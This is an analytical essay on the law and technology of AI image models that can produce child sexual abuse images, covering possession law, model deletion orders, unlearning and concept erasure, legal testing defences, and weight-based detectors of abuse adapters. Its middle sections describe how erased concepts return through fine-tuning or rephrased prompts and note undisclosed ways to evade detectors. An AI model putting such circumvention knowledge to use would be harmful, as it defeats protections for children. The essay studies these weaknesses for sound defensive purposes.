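People who defend open weights argue that a minority of users cause the harm while everyone else benefits. Outsiders can inspect a model, repeat experiments on it and adapt it without asking a company's permission or having their lawful requests recorded. Even the Internet Watch Foundation accepts that open technology supports legitimate research and innovation. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues warn that current German law may unintentionally criminalise researchers who share weights, and that small firms that only fine-tune someone else's model might have to pay for extensive moderation.

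Open release would keep most of those benefits even if developers had to clean the training data and test the model before publishing it. The argument is a stronger objection to banning open release, or to holding developers liable for everything that strangers later do with the model.

The case for a duty at release is that a developer cannot recall weights once people have copied them. Competition also discourages voluntary caution. If the plaintiffs are right about Stability, it made a safer model, lost users and then loosened its safeguards. A rule that applied to every developer would make such a retreat harder and keep careful developers from losing customers to careless ones.

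Opponents reply that determined offenders can undo safeguards with further training or keep using older models. But a duty would still stop people who are merely curious or impulsive, and app makers who use whatever model is convenient. An American version would also face constitutional objections. CyberScoop reports that Musk has invoked the First Amendment to challenge a Minnesota ban on "nudification" technology, which carries a fine of $500,000 per violation.

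A civil duty would suit developers better than the threat of prosecution for aiding strangers, because they could comply without guessing what a court would later infer about their state of mind. The EU's ban on unsafe generators already works partly this way. The duty should cover the safeguards available on the day of release, and only those who still offer the file should have to keep updating it or withdraw it. The Canadian company would then have to fix the model on its own website, but a researcher would not become a criminal if a permanent archive kept her old model.

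## Whether removing a capability ends liability

A developer who has to fix a model needs to know what fix is enough. Suppose the Canadian company learns that its general image model reproduces a known abuse photograph almost exactly and also makes new abuse images on request. The company could destroy the model, train a new one, edit the weights or add a filter. These repairs have different effects, and the law has no single standard for when stored content is gone.

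### When stored data count as gone

The leading English case is *R v Porter* (2006). *Deleted data may not amount to possession*, a digital forensics forum post by trewmte, reproduces the judgment. Police raided Porter's house in November 2002 and recovered 3,575 still images and 40 films from his computers. He had put 875 of the stills and seven of the films in the recycle bin and emptied it. The other 2,700 stills survived only as traces in a photo viewer's database, and recovering them took equipment that the US government supplied and the public could not get. The prosecution accepted that Porter did not possess those traces, but argued that he did possess the files from the recycle bin because he could have downloaded software to recover them. There was no evidence that he had tried.

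The Court of Appeal held that a deleted image is within someone's control if, for example, he can bring it up on his screen, print it or send it to somebody. The jury has to decide whether he can, taking into account his skills and the software he owns. The court rejected the trial judge's direction that a man who has the disk has the image because a deleted file is still a file. It quashed the two possession convictions because the judge had never asked the jury to decide whether the images were within Porter's control. The court left open the possibility that Porter, who worked in information technology, had possessed the files.

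In *R v Rowe* (2008), the Court of Appeal followed *Porter* and found convictions over deleted files unsafe because the defendant did not appear to have the specialist software needed to retrieve them, Law Gazette's *Computers* reports. In 2012, the court held that a trial judge should have followed *Porter* in directing a jury about deleted images, according to *R v John Leonard (2012)*, a 2012 note from LCCSA, a London solicitors' association.

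Under this test, two people can own identical disks while only one possesses the images. If a court applied it to weights, an engineer who knows how to extract memorised pictures might possess a photograph while an illustrator with the same file would not. The judges in *Porter* also expected the answer to change as technology improved and more people learned to use it. If somebody published an easy extraction tool, a photograph could come within the control of thousands of people whose copies of the model had not changed.

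A defendant would still have to know about the image. The judges suggested, without deciding the point, that the prosecution must prove the defendant did not believe the image was beyond his control. On that view, a company that honestly but wrongly believed it had erased a photograph from its weights would not be guilty of possessing it.

European data protection law requires more of the company. The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) advises national regulators on when a model trained on personal data is anonymous, and so outside the law. The Board accepted that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood that anyone could extract such data directly, or obtain it through queries, even by accident, is insignificant. Regulators must consider every means of obtaining the data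 that the company or another person is reasonably likely to use. They may therefore demand more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can access. Passing a test shows only that the model resists the attacks in that test. A company that cannot document its claim of anonymity may be in breach for that reason alone.

The strictest wording is in section 102 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which was not in force in late August 2026. It lets a court order a convicted offender to put a photograph or film beyond use. Stored data count as deleted only if they are "irrecoverable", but the section does not specify who must be unable to recover them. The offender need only meet this standard "so far as is reasonably practicable", which softens it considerably. Disobeying an order without a reasonable excuse carries up to five years in prison.

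These image deletion orders are available for offences such as sharing intimate photographs or making fake ones of adults, but not for the child abuse image offences. They extend to data "capable of conversion" into a photograph, so the dispute about weights could arise here too. If a man were convicted of using an adapter to make fake nudes of a colleague, the court could order him to delete the pictures. It could order him to delete the adapter as well only if the adapter had memorised such a picture, or if the court accepted the broad view that weights contain everything they can generate.

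| Rule | What it covers | Whose ability to recover the content matters | When the content is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Porter* | Possession of indecent photographs of children | The defendant's | When he cannot retrieve it |
| Data protection opinion | Personal data in AI models | The company's and other people's, by any means they are reasonably likely to use | When the likelihood of obtaining it is insignificant |
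| Image deletion orders | Intimate images that a convicted offender holds | Not stated | When it is irrecoverable, so far as is reasonably practicable |

Nobody wrote these rules for unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses particular data or a particular capability. The Board mentions it only briefly, as one of several measures that might reduce the effect on the people whose data a company used. In England, *Porter* governs possession charges. A company that met the Board's standard for a particular photograph would face little risk under *Porter*, because if nobody can realistically extract the picture, neither can the company. But a company could lack possession under *Porter* and still fail the Board's standard, because a specialist may be able to extract a picture that the company cannot.

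### Orders to destroy a model

A regulator can order a company to destroy a model without deciding what the model contains. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, did this in a 2021 settlement with Everalbum, the maker of the photo storage app Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had turned on face recognition for most users without asking them, and had promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts but kept them. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos, along with the models and algorithms it had developed using its users' photos.

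According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2021), the order covered models developed "in whole or in part" with the users' biometric information. The company would therefore have to delete a model even if most of its training data were lawful, and the FTC did not have to show that the model had memorised anybody's face. The order prevents a company from keeping the benefit of data it misused. It does not imply that the model contains the data, so it is weak support for the view that weights trained on illegal images are illegal images.

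Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. The law review article *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* dates the FTC's first use of it to 2019. It describes how regulators and litigants extended the remedy from models built on unlawfully collected data to models whose use causes harm, and concludes that the remedy is often inappropriate.

The FTC now seems less keen on deletion remedies. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes FTC commissioner Mark Meador as saying that people see such deletions as "the more extreme measures". On the same day in March 2026, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014. The settlement required no deletion. Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of wrongdoing, still deleted three million photos and the face recognition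 models it had trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). It did so nearly twelve years after asking for the data, and did not say how long it had used the models.

European regulators can also order a company to erase a model trained on unlawfully processed data. The EDPB told them to consider whether erasure would be proportionate and whether a lesser step, such as retraining, would correct the violation. Destroying an adapter trained to produce abuse images is plainly proportionate, because the file is small and has no lawful use worth preserving. Destroying a general model because it memorised one photograph would harm lawful users far more, and it would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

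### Exact and approximate unlearning

Most developers would prefer to keep the model and remove only its ability to generate illegal content. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two aims that people often confuse: removing the influence of particular training data from the weights, and suppressing particular content in the model's output.

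For removal, the strictest standard is exact unlearning, which means that the resulting model is distributed as if it had never trained on the data. The word "distributed" is there because training involves chance. A computer that goes through the same pictures in a different order ends up with different weights, so one cannot ask for the very file that training without the data would have produced. One can ask that every possible result be exactly as likely as it would have been. Let D be the full dataset, S the part to remove, A the training procedure and U the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if, for every set T of possible models,

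Pr[U(A(D), D, S) ∈ T] = Pr[A(D without S) ∈ T].

The obvious way to satisfy this is to discard the model and train another without S. That costs as much as training the first one, which is often too expensive for the largest models.

A developer can reduce the cost by planning ahead. For example, it could divide its data into a hundred parts, train a separate model on each and combine their outputs. To remove a picture, it would then retrain only the model trained on it. But a developer can't apply this method to a model it has already trained in the usual way, and Bogen and colleagues consider such methods very expensive for generative AI even when planned for.

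Approximate unlearning edits the existing weights so that the result is close to a retrained model. One common definition allows the two probabilities to differ by a small factor:

e^(−ε) × Pr[A(D without S) ∈ T] ≤ Pr[U(A(D), D, S) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D without S) ∈ T].

If ε is zero, this is exact unlearning. If ε is 0.1, no result can be more than about 10.5 per cent likelier than it would be after retraining. The edit usually takes much less computation than retraining, but nearly all the methods with a proof of such a limit are for models that sort things into categories, not models that generate pictures. The proofs also rest on mathematical assumptions that real systems do not always meet.

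Both definitions depend on how a model was made, so nobody can confirm that a model meets them by inspecting its weights. In principle, training with or without the photograph could produce the same weights. A company that says it has unlearned an abuse image would need training records to prove it. It could instead show that nobody can extract the image, but that is a different claim.

Even exact unlearning removes only the examples the developer identifies for removal. If a photograph appears in the data fifty times, in slightly different crops, and the developer finds forty-nine of them, the model can still learn from the last copy though the procedure works perfectly. Data filtering has the same weakness, and it cannot repair an existing model. It costs less than retraining because the developer filters before training and pays for only one training run, but it requires checking every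 picture in the dataset and mistakenly discards some innocent ones.

### Editing out a concept

Developers of image models more often try concept erasure, which changes the weights to stop the model from drawing a particular thing, such as a cartoon character. Some versions train the model a little further, and others calculate the change directly. Neither requires the original dataset or a full training run. These methods make an output less likely but don't guarantee that any training picture has been removed from the weights, so Bogen and colleagues would class them as suppression.

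Erasing a concept can make a model worse at generating other pictures. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) compares several methods on an early version of Stable Diffusion, scoring how thoroughly each erased the concepts and how well the model's other pictures matched their prompts. The paper's proposed method raised the erasure score from 14.17 to 96.83 per cent, while the prompt-matching score fell only slightly, from 25.75 to 24.57. Another method reached 100 per cent erasure, but its prompt-matching score fell to 14.07.

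Even with a score near 97 per cent, a user could probably still get the erased concept by trying repeatedly. If three pictures in every hundred showed it, and each attempt were independent, someone who generated a hundred pictures would have about a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one that did. Such scores also may not hold outside the test. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026) points to evidence that fixed lists of test prompts overestimate how robust erasure is, because models that pass can still produce the concept when users ask for it indirectly.

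Further training can also reverse the edit. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) cites research in which an erased concept returned after fine-tuning on a few examples, and infers that current methods mostly break the link between words and pictures without fully removing the concept. *VisualErase* (2026) supports this inference by citing other work that recovered erased concepts without using text.

For a possession charge, it matters how a model regained the removed content. When researchers revive a concept by showing the model new examples of it, some of what returns may have come from those examples. This shows that the capability is easy to restore, but not that any particular photograph was still in the file. Bogen and colleagues mention stronger evidence from a language model that had been made to unlearn information about biological hazards. It regained the ability to answer questions about them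 after further training on harmless, unrelated material. That material did not supply the answers, so most of the information had presumably stayed in the weights. If a known photograph came back in the same way, a court would have good reason to treat it as a recovered deleted file.

These studies are about removing concepts, usually harmless ones such as celebrities and cartoon characters. They do not show whether an edit can reliably remove one memorised photograph. That could be easier, since the developer knows exactly what to remove.

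Filtering material out of the training data may work for longer than removing it from a trained model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering gave open-weight language models safeguards that resist tampering. That seems to conflict with the image experiments of Creţu and colleagues, in which further training on pictures of children undid most of the benefit of filtering. The results may differ because the language models had more to learn. A language model that has never read about a technical subject lacks a large body of connected facts, whereas an image model that can already draw adults and playgrounds may need only a few examples to learn to draw a child.

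### Removing the data without preventing the output

Retraining a model without the abuse images may not stop it from producing new ones, because it can combine what it learned from lawful pictures. Bogen and colleagues give a harmless example from an image model called CommonCanvas. Its developers trained it only on openly licensed pictures, so the dataset included no unlicensed copies of Disney's drawings, but it did include people's own photographs, some of which showed Mickey Mouse. When asked for Mickey Mouse, the model produced an image that a court might well find too similar to Disney's character.

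The developers could also have removed those photographs, and then perhaps other cartoon mice, but eventually they would have been removing things that nobody objects to. Bogen and colleagues accept that removal may be necessary where the training data include illegal content, such as abuse material, but say it would still not be sufficient.

A filter that checks pictures before users see them can suppress new abuse images as well as memorised ones, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged. The filter must also be able to recognise what it blocks, so a company may have to keep information about the forbidden material elsewhere in its system.

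Bogen and colleagues doubt that better technology will close these gaps soon, and suggest that judges and regulators ask whether a developer took reasonable steps. That test works well for a rule about safeguards, which largely concerns effort, but less well for possession, because a man who tried hard to delete an illegal photograph, failed, and knows he can still open it still possesses it.

### The repaired model under each rule

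The Canadian company's model has memorised the photograph and can also generate new abuse images. Most fixes address one of these problems better than the other.

| Repair | Is the photograph still in the file? | Can people still make new abuse images? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain without abuse images | No, if the company found every copy | Often, by combining lawful concepts |
| Edit the weights to erase a concept | Possibly | Less easily, unless they find a way round the edit or reverse it |
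| Filter what the website produces | Yes | Rarely through the website, but easily with the bare weights |
| Destroy the file | No | Not with that copy |

If weights can contain memorised images, a company can end its possession by retraining the model without those images and deleting the old weights, even if the new model is just as capable as the old one. If it keeps a backup so that engineers can compare the two versions, it still has a file that can reproduce the images and that its engineers know how to open.

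A filter may satisfy the EU's rule on safeguards, but it leaves the photograph in the weights. The company can also bypass its own filter whenever it likes, which counts as control under *Porter*. A company could therefore comply with the AI Act and still possess an illegal image, at least if it were in England and knew what the file held. Retraining the model could remove the photograph, but the company would still break the EU rule if it released the new model with no safeguards against new abuse images.

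Concept erasure is the hardest repair to assess. Under the EU rule, an edit that only fine-tuning can reverse might count as a safeguard, but one that fails when a user rephrases the request would not. A company charged with possession would say it believed it could no longer retrieve the photograph. That would be easy to believe if it had tested the edit thoroughly, but less so if it had run only one list of prompts, because much research warns against relying on such tests.

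People who hold that weights contain only learned patterns, or that the law should punish only images and conduct, would let the company keep the file without any of these repairs. They may still want the company to make the repairs, because a model that refuses to produce abuse images leads to fewer such images, whatever its weights contain.

### Offences already committed

Successful unlearning might end possession from that day on, but it does not undo earlier possession. The judges in *Porter* remarked that the question would not have arisen if prosecutors had charged Porter with possessing the images between viewing and deleting them. The jury had also convicted him on fifteen counts of *making* indecent photographs, and his appeal did not concern those. An offender who wipes a memorised photograph from his adapter the night before a police raid may have a defence to a charge of possessing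 it on the day of the raid, but not to a charge covering the previous month if the police can prove what the adapter held then.

A developer that unknowingly trained on abuse images is in a better position, because it could rely on its ignorance until it was told. After that, it would struggle to use the defence for people who receive an image unasked and do not keep it for an unreasonable time, since it collected the training data itself. It would probably have to argue that it had a legitimate reason for keeping the weights a little longer. Reporting the discovery and preserving evidence for the police would be good reasons for a short delay, but selling access to the old model for six months while a new one trains would not. A cautious company would therefore withdraw the model at once and repair it afterwards.

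Data protection law similarly separates an earlier breach from later use. If a company trains a model unlawfully and then makes it truly anonymous, the EDPB considers that the breach should not affect the model's later use. Regulators can still punish the company for the training, and they should not accept its claim that the model is anonymous without evidence.

The British tool offence raises a different difficulty, because it depends on why somebody made a file. Suppose that, once section 72 is in force, a man makes an adapter to produce abuse images and later edits it so that it no longer produces them. He committed the offence of making a CSA image-generator when he made the adapter, but it is less clear whether he still possesses one. On a literal reading he does, because the adapter is still something made for that use. A court might instead say that he has adapted it into something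 else.

Parliament addressed the same problem for guns in section 8 of the Firearms (Amendment) Act 1988, which presumes that a gun is no longer a firearm if an approved body has marked it and certified in writing that it can no longer fire. Section 72 has no equivalent, and one would be hard to write while a few examples can restore an erased concept. Few people with an innocent purpose would need one, since anyone who wants to be rid of such an adapter can delete it.

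## How capability can be tested and removed within the law

A company that edits its model to stop it producing abuse images will want to check that the edit worked. For most kinds of output, it could request the removed content a few thousand times and count how often it appeared. But each abuse image generated this way is a new crime, because the tester has made an indecent pseudo-photograph. According to *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026), even an unsuccessful attempt to generate such an image is unlawful in the United States. A tester can therefore break the law even if the model refuses every request.

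In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, the Home Office minister Hanson (2025) complained that developers can neither tell when their safeguards fail nor check that a repair has worked. Offenders do not have this problem, so they may know more than developers about what a model can do.

### The British testing defence

Parliament dealt with this in sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Section 111 lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give a defence to people the Secretary of State has authorised to test technology. The power came into force on 29 June 2026, but the Secretary of State does not appear to have made any regulations by the end of August, and nobody can rely on the defence until that happens.

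Without it, testers have narrower protection. The Protection of Children Act 1978 excuses someone who proves that he had to make an image to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A company checking a product before launch might persuade a court that this defence covers its test, but few lawyers would advise relying on it.

Under section 111, an authorised person may investigate whether somebody made or adapted a technology to create illegal material, and may test whether people could use it that way, whatever its makers intended. An earlier version of the bill covered only investigations of CSA image-generators, according to the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* of 12 November 2025. The wider wording matters because most developers want to test general models, which are not image-generators in the legal sense.

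Section 112 lists the offences that the defence can cover. They include making, distributing and possessing indecent photographs of children, possessing prohibited images or a paedophile manual, the new image-generator offence, extreme pornography, and some offences involving intimate images of adults. Because the list includes paedophile manuals, an authorised tester could ask a language model for grooming advice as well as asking an image model for pictures.

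The list in section 112, as it stood in August, seems to have a gap. It does not mention section 107 of the same Act, which makes it an offence to possess realistic pornography in which somebody appears to be under 16. Its literal wording would cover many of the images that a test might produce. Testers could argue that they had a legitimate reason for possessing the images, which is a defence to that offence. Ministers can also add the offence to the list by regulations, a power the Home Office wanted for oversights like this one.

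The Act does not limit who may receive authorisation. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* mentions AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, and the memorandum adds civil servants. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* expects only "a small number" of organisations to be authorised. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but not each authorisation.

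The Secretary of State can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees for it, and suspend or withdraw it. AISI and the Home Office planned to consult experts on conditions that would prevent leaks, limit the tests and protect the staff who run them. The regulations may make breaking a condition a crime, punishable only by a fine. They will also need to specify whether a tester who breaks a condition loses the defence. A tester who loses it could face up to ten years in prison for making the images.

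### Whether the defence covers repairs

The Act mentions only activities carried out "in the course of, or in connection with, testing", but ministers have sometimes described the defence as if it also covered fixing a model. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, Lord Hanson says it could let a company "design out harmful outputs". In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister promises that developers will be able to "directly test for and address vulnerabilities".

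For a general model this usually makes no difference. Editing lawful software needs no defence, so an authorised company can test the model, change it and test it again. It matters when the repair would itself be an offence. A company might need illegal images to remove a model's ability to generate them, or might make several working copies of a model that has memorised an abuse photograph. A university might want to keep specialised adapters for a year while it develops a method of disabling them.

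A court could accept that keeping a model between two tests is connected with testing, but it would be harder to say the same of a year of retraining. The image-generator offence has a defence for acts done to prevent crime, which might protect the university, but that defence does not apply to the photograph offences. The regulations could remove much of the doubt by stating which repair work counts as connected with a test.

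### The European Union and the United States

The EU has no common licence for testing. Its 2011 directive on child sexual abuse requires member states to punish the image offences only when people commit them "without right". According to the directive's preamble, this wording allows national defences for material with a medical, scientific or similar purpose, and for authorities that hold material to investigate crime. Member states do not have to create these defences, so a test that is lawful in one country may be a crime in another.

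This is hard to reconcile with the EU's new ban on unsafe generators, under which providers are expected to show that their safeguards work. A provider has a strong reason to test its model directly, but national law alone determines whether it may.

*How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reported that American companies have no federal protection for such tests. Federal law gives a defence to people who possessed fewer than three images and promptly destroyed or reported them, but a tester needs hundreds of results. The *Anderegg* ruling does not help either, because it protects possession in a private home. Arkansas has exempted adversarial testing from its possession law, but that exemption does not cover federal crimes.

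Pfefferkorn told Mithani that the best solution would be for Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour. The Justice Department could also promise not to prosecute good-faith testers, as it did for computer security researchers in 2022. A later administration could withdraw that promise or an executive order. The department could make private agreements with individual companies, though Pfefferkorn doubts this would work for a whole industry.

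Several bills come near the problem without solving it:

- congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025) describes protection from civil claims for companies that follow a federal framework when they screen training data. It does not concern tests of finished models.
- BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025) describes a bill, sent from one chamber of Congress to the other in May 2026, that would protect approved cloud companies when they store abuse material for police and prosecutors.
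- PolicyRisk's *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) describes a Senate bill that would require the US standards agency NIST to develop benchmarks and tests for this capability. Whoever ran a test that generated images would still need legal authority to do so.

For now, companies that aren't authorised to handle abuse material must work through organisations that are. An engineer at Thorn, an American non-profit that builds tools for detecting such material, told Mithani that his team sometimes can't improve its software until partners report how it performed. Thorn would test more models itself if it knew which parts of the work were legally risky.

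### Examining an adapter without producing a picture

Two research teams have avoided the problem by examining adapters without looking at any images. Suriyakumar and colleagues, who work at MIT, Boston University and Thorn, load an adapter into its base model and start the image-making process from random static, without a prompt. They record the numbers that pass through some of the network's inner layers, but never turn the result into a picture. If H_t(Δ, ν_j) is the record for adapter Δ at step t, starting from static ν_j, the adapter's signature is the average over m samples of static and T steps:

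Φ(Δ) = (1/mT) × Σ_j Σ_t H_t(Δ, ν_j).

A simple classifier then learns which signatures belong to which kind of adapter. The researchers first tested this on adapters they had trained themselves, 1,000 on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography. With two of the three base models, a classifier that used the raw weights did better on datasets it had not seen before. But it could also tell one harmless dataset from another, which suggests that it had learned quirks of the datasets instead of their subject. The signatures depended much less on such quirks.

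The same difference appeared with adapters from a public model-sharing site. The researchers rescaled the weights, which changes their size but not what the adapter does. Each classifier's score is how often it would rank a random adapter of the unwanted kind above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After rescaling, the raw-weights score fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while the signature score rose slightly, from 0.924 to 0.943.

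The researchers then tested the method on adapters specialised for abuse images. They never possessed these files, which stayed with organisations authorised to hold them, and deliberately published nothing about where the files came from. For comparison, they used about 1,000 adapters from the public site.

| Base model | Illegal adapters tested | Illegal adapters found | Ordinary adapters wrongly flagged | Miss rate still plausible from a sample this small |
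|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | All | Under 1 per cent | Up to about 15 per cent |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | All | Under 1 per cent | Up to about 8 per cent |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | All | 4.21 per cent | Up to about 4 per cent |

The last column is a standard 95 per cent bound, which assumes the illegal adapters were a random sample of those in circulation, though they probably were not. The raw-weights classifier did much worse at separating illegal adapters from lawful ones, scoring between 0.68 and 0.87. The method also flagged some adapters labelled as adult pornography, and Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that a few of these may have been trained on abuse images.

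Even a low error rate would give a large site many false alarms. Suppose users upload 100,000 adapters, of which 100 are illegal, and the method finds all 100 but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Only about one in eleven of the 1,099 flagged files would be illegal. A flag is therefore a good reason for somebody with legal authority to examine a file, but poor proof against the person who uploaded it.

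Running the model may also carry some legal risk. Many image generators work on a compressed version of the picture, which a separate part of the program turns into pixels at the end. If a tester runs an abuse adapter through every step except that one, the computer may briefly hold data "capable of conversion" into an indecent pseudo-photograph. A prosecution seems unlikely, but a cautious site would want authorisation first. Suriyakumar and colleagues used random static instead of searching for the inputs that best expose an abuse adapter, because they worried that such a search might drift towards generating the images and look like an intention to do so.

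Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute avoid this risk in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* by never running the model. They look only at BA, the table of changes that an adapter adds to a layer. In the simplest case, BA has the form γwaᵀ, where a is the cue the layer responds to, w is the direction in which the adapter pushes the layer's output, and γ is the strength of the push. For an input x, the adapter adds γ(aᵀx)w. Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, recovers w whatever the strength. The researchers feed these directions from many layers into a simple classifier.

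The team trained 957 harmless adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, on subjects such as birds, textures, landscapes and computer-generated faces of different ages, and used no illegal ones. The classifier scored 0.993 at distinguishing adapters trained on faces of children, teenagers and adults, while the older method of Suriyakumar and colleagues scored 0.967. Across all seven kinds of subject, the older method scored slightly higher, at 0.986 to 0.976. Combining the two methods gave a score of at least 0.993.

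The age classifier also rightly gave no confident answer for any of 627 adapters unrelated to age. When the team trained adapters on mixtures of adult and child faces, the classifier's "child" score rose with the share of child faces and passed the midpoint at about 55 per cent. An adapter trained on a minority of child faces might therefore go undetected unless a site set a lower threshold.

A screening tool needs to detect sexual content as well as age. The classifier would flag a grandfather's adapter for illustrating stories about his granddaughter, and Africa and colleagues did not test whether it could recognise sexual content involving children. Their method also does not cover changes to the part of the model that processes prompts. They found two moderately effective ways to evade it and withheld the details.

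Both methods detect specialisation, which is narrower than capability. They cannot show that a repaired general model has lost the capability, and a user might combine two adapters that each look harmless. They also cannot show why somebody made an adapter, which the British offence depends on.

### What each view would allow a laboratory to do

Suppose a university wants to study a general model whose developer unknowingly trained it on abuse images, and then find a way to remove whatever the model learned from them. The four views of the law would affect the project differently.

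| View | May it keep the model? | Does finding a problem create guilt? | What are harmless stand-ins good for? | Who could certify the removal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights can contain images | Yes, unless it knows that the model has memorised one; then it needs a defence | It can, if the finding is a memorised picture; on the broad version, any capability will do | Testing whether a method removes memorised photographs | Someone who may lawfully compare outputs with the original |
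| Weights hold learned patterns | Yes | No | Making the model safer, not avoiding liability | Nobody needs to |
| Weights are a tool | Yes, but it needs a defence to keep a specialised adapter | Not for a general model; with an adapter, the laboratory can no longer plead ignorance | Training detectors; they reveal little about a maker's purpose | Nobody under the British offence; EU regulators can judge safeguards |
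| Punish only images and conduct | Yes, and adapters too | No, though generating images to find the problem is a crime | Estimating how often users could get new abuse images | Any competent tester who generates no illegal images |

If the model has memorised an abuse photograph, the university could argue that research is a legitimate reason for possessing it. In *Atkins*, the English case about images in a computer's cache, a lecturer made that argument. The court asked whether such a defendant was a genuine researcher with no alternative to possessing the material. As harmless substitutes improve, researchers will find it harder to argue that they had no alternative. The defence covers only possession, and downloading counts as *making*, so a laboratory that already has the model is safer than one that downloads a copy after reading about its contents.

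The view that weights can contain images also gives developers a reason not to test their models. A company that tests carefully may find a memorised photograph and have to withdraw its product, while one that never tests can say it had no cause to suspect one. Hiring an authorised charity would not solve this, because section 111 protects only authorised people. Once the charity reported its findings, the company would know what its file contained and would need a defence of its own. Parliament could reduce the problem by giving any company that reports such a finding a fixed period in which to withdraw and repair the model.

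The EU's rule on safeguards, by contrast, gives providers a reason to test, because declining to test does not protect them and testing may help them comply.

### How far stand-ins can prove a removal

Tests on lawful stand-ins are better evidence that an editing method fails than that it works. If a method cannot stop a model from generating a cartoon character, nobody should trust it to stop the model from generating abuse images. A method that works on the character may still fail on abuse images, because the model can rebuild that concept from many lawful pictures. Creţu and colleagues used a closer stand-in, a child wearing glasses, which also combines two concepts.

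Researchers could test the removal of memorised photographs more directly by training a model on harmless pictures, repeating each as often as a known abuse image appeared in a contaminated dataset. They would then apply the removal method and try to extract the pictures. The result would show how well the method removes photographs repeated that often, without anyone handling illegal material. It would not prove that another model no longer contained a particular abuse photograph.

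Another lawful approach is to test whether a model can generate the separate elements of an illegal image. Thorn suggests treating a model as capable of producing sexual images of children if it can draw both children and nude adults, according to Mithani. This is a cautious way to decide which models need safeguards, but a poor test of whether a developer has removed the capability, because a model that can no longer combine the two elements would still fail if it could draw each one separately.

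Certifying that a model lacks the capability is harder still. Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human proposed a class of models "incapable" of generating abuse images, but no finite number of requests can prove that a model belongs in it. An authorised tester who made 3,000 independent requests and got no illegal image could be about 95 per cent confident that requests of the same kind succeed less than once in a thousand times. Different prompts might succeed more often, and further training might restore the capability.

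A useful certificate would therefore state which version of the weights the tester examined, what he asked for, how many attempts he made and whether he tried to reverse the repair. To check for a memorised photograph, he would also have to compare the outputs with the original, which only the police and a few child protection organisations may normally hold. Section 111 does not give such a certificate legal force. A regulator might accept it as evidence of reasonable safeguards, but a court trying a possession charge would still decide for itself.

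### The case against a broad exemption

An exemption for anyone who claims to be testing a model would be easy to abuse. Mithani reports a fear that offenders would pose as safety workers. Pfefferkorn proposes protecting only a particular company's employees and contractors. That would exclude most impostors, though an offender could still set up a company or already work for one. The British scheme guards against abuse better because the government chooses the testers and can inspect what they do.

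Genuine tests can also cause harm, because they produce new abuse images that may leak, distress the people who check them or resemble real children. Supporters of testing can reply that a few hundred images in a secure laboratory are better than thousands made by users after release. This is convincing only if the developer acts on the results, since a company that releases a failing model unchanged has created illegal images without preventing any. Authorisations could therefore require testers to use methods that generate no images where those would suffice, and to record what the developer did about any failure.

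Pfefferkorn told Mithani that some opponents in Washington see legal protection for testers as a favour to large technology companies, which they would rather punish. But a safe harbour for testing need not stop victims from suing a company over the model it releases, and they would have better evidence if the company had to keep its test results.

A very narrow exemption also has drawbacks. If Britain authorises only a few organisations, then academics and small developers of open-weight models will have to wait for them or rely on stand-ins, and fees may deter those who could otherwise qualify. Ministers could give universities a simpler authorisation for methods that never produce a viewable picture, and reserve the strictest conditions for tests that do. The simpler authorisation would suit the work of Suriyakumar and colleagues, who needed lawful access to illegal adapters but did not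 need to see the pictures they could generate.
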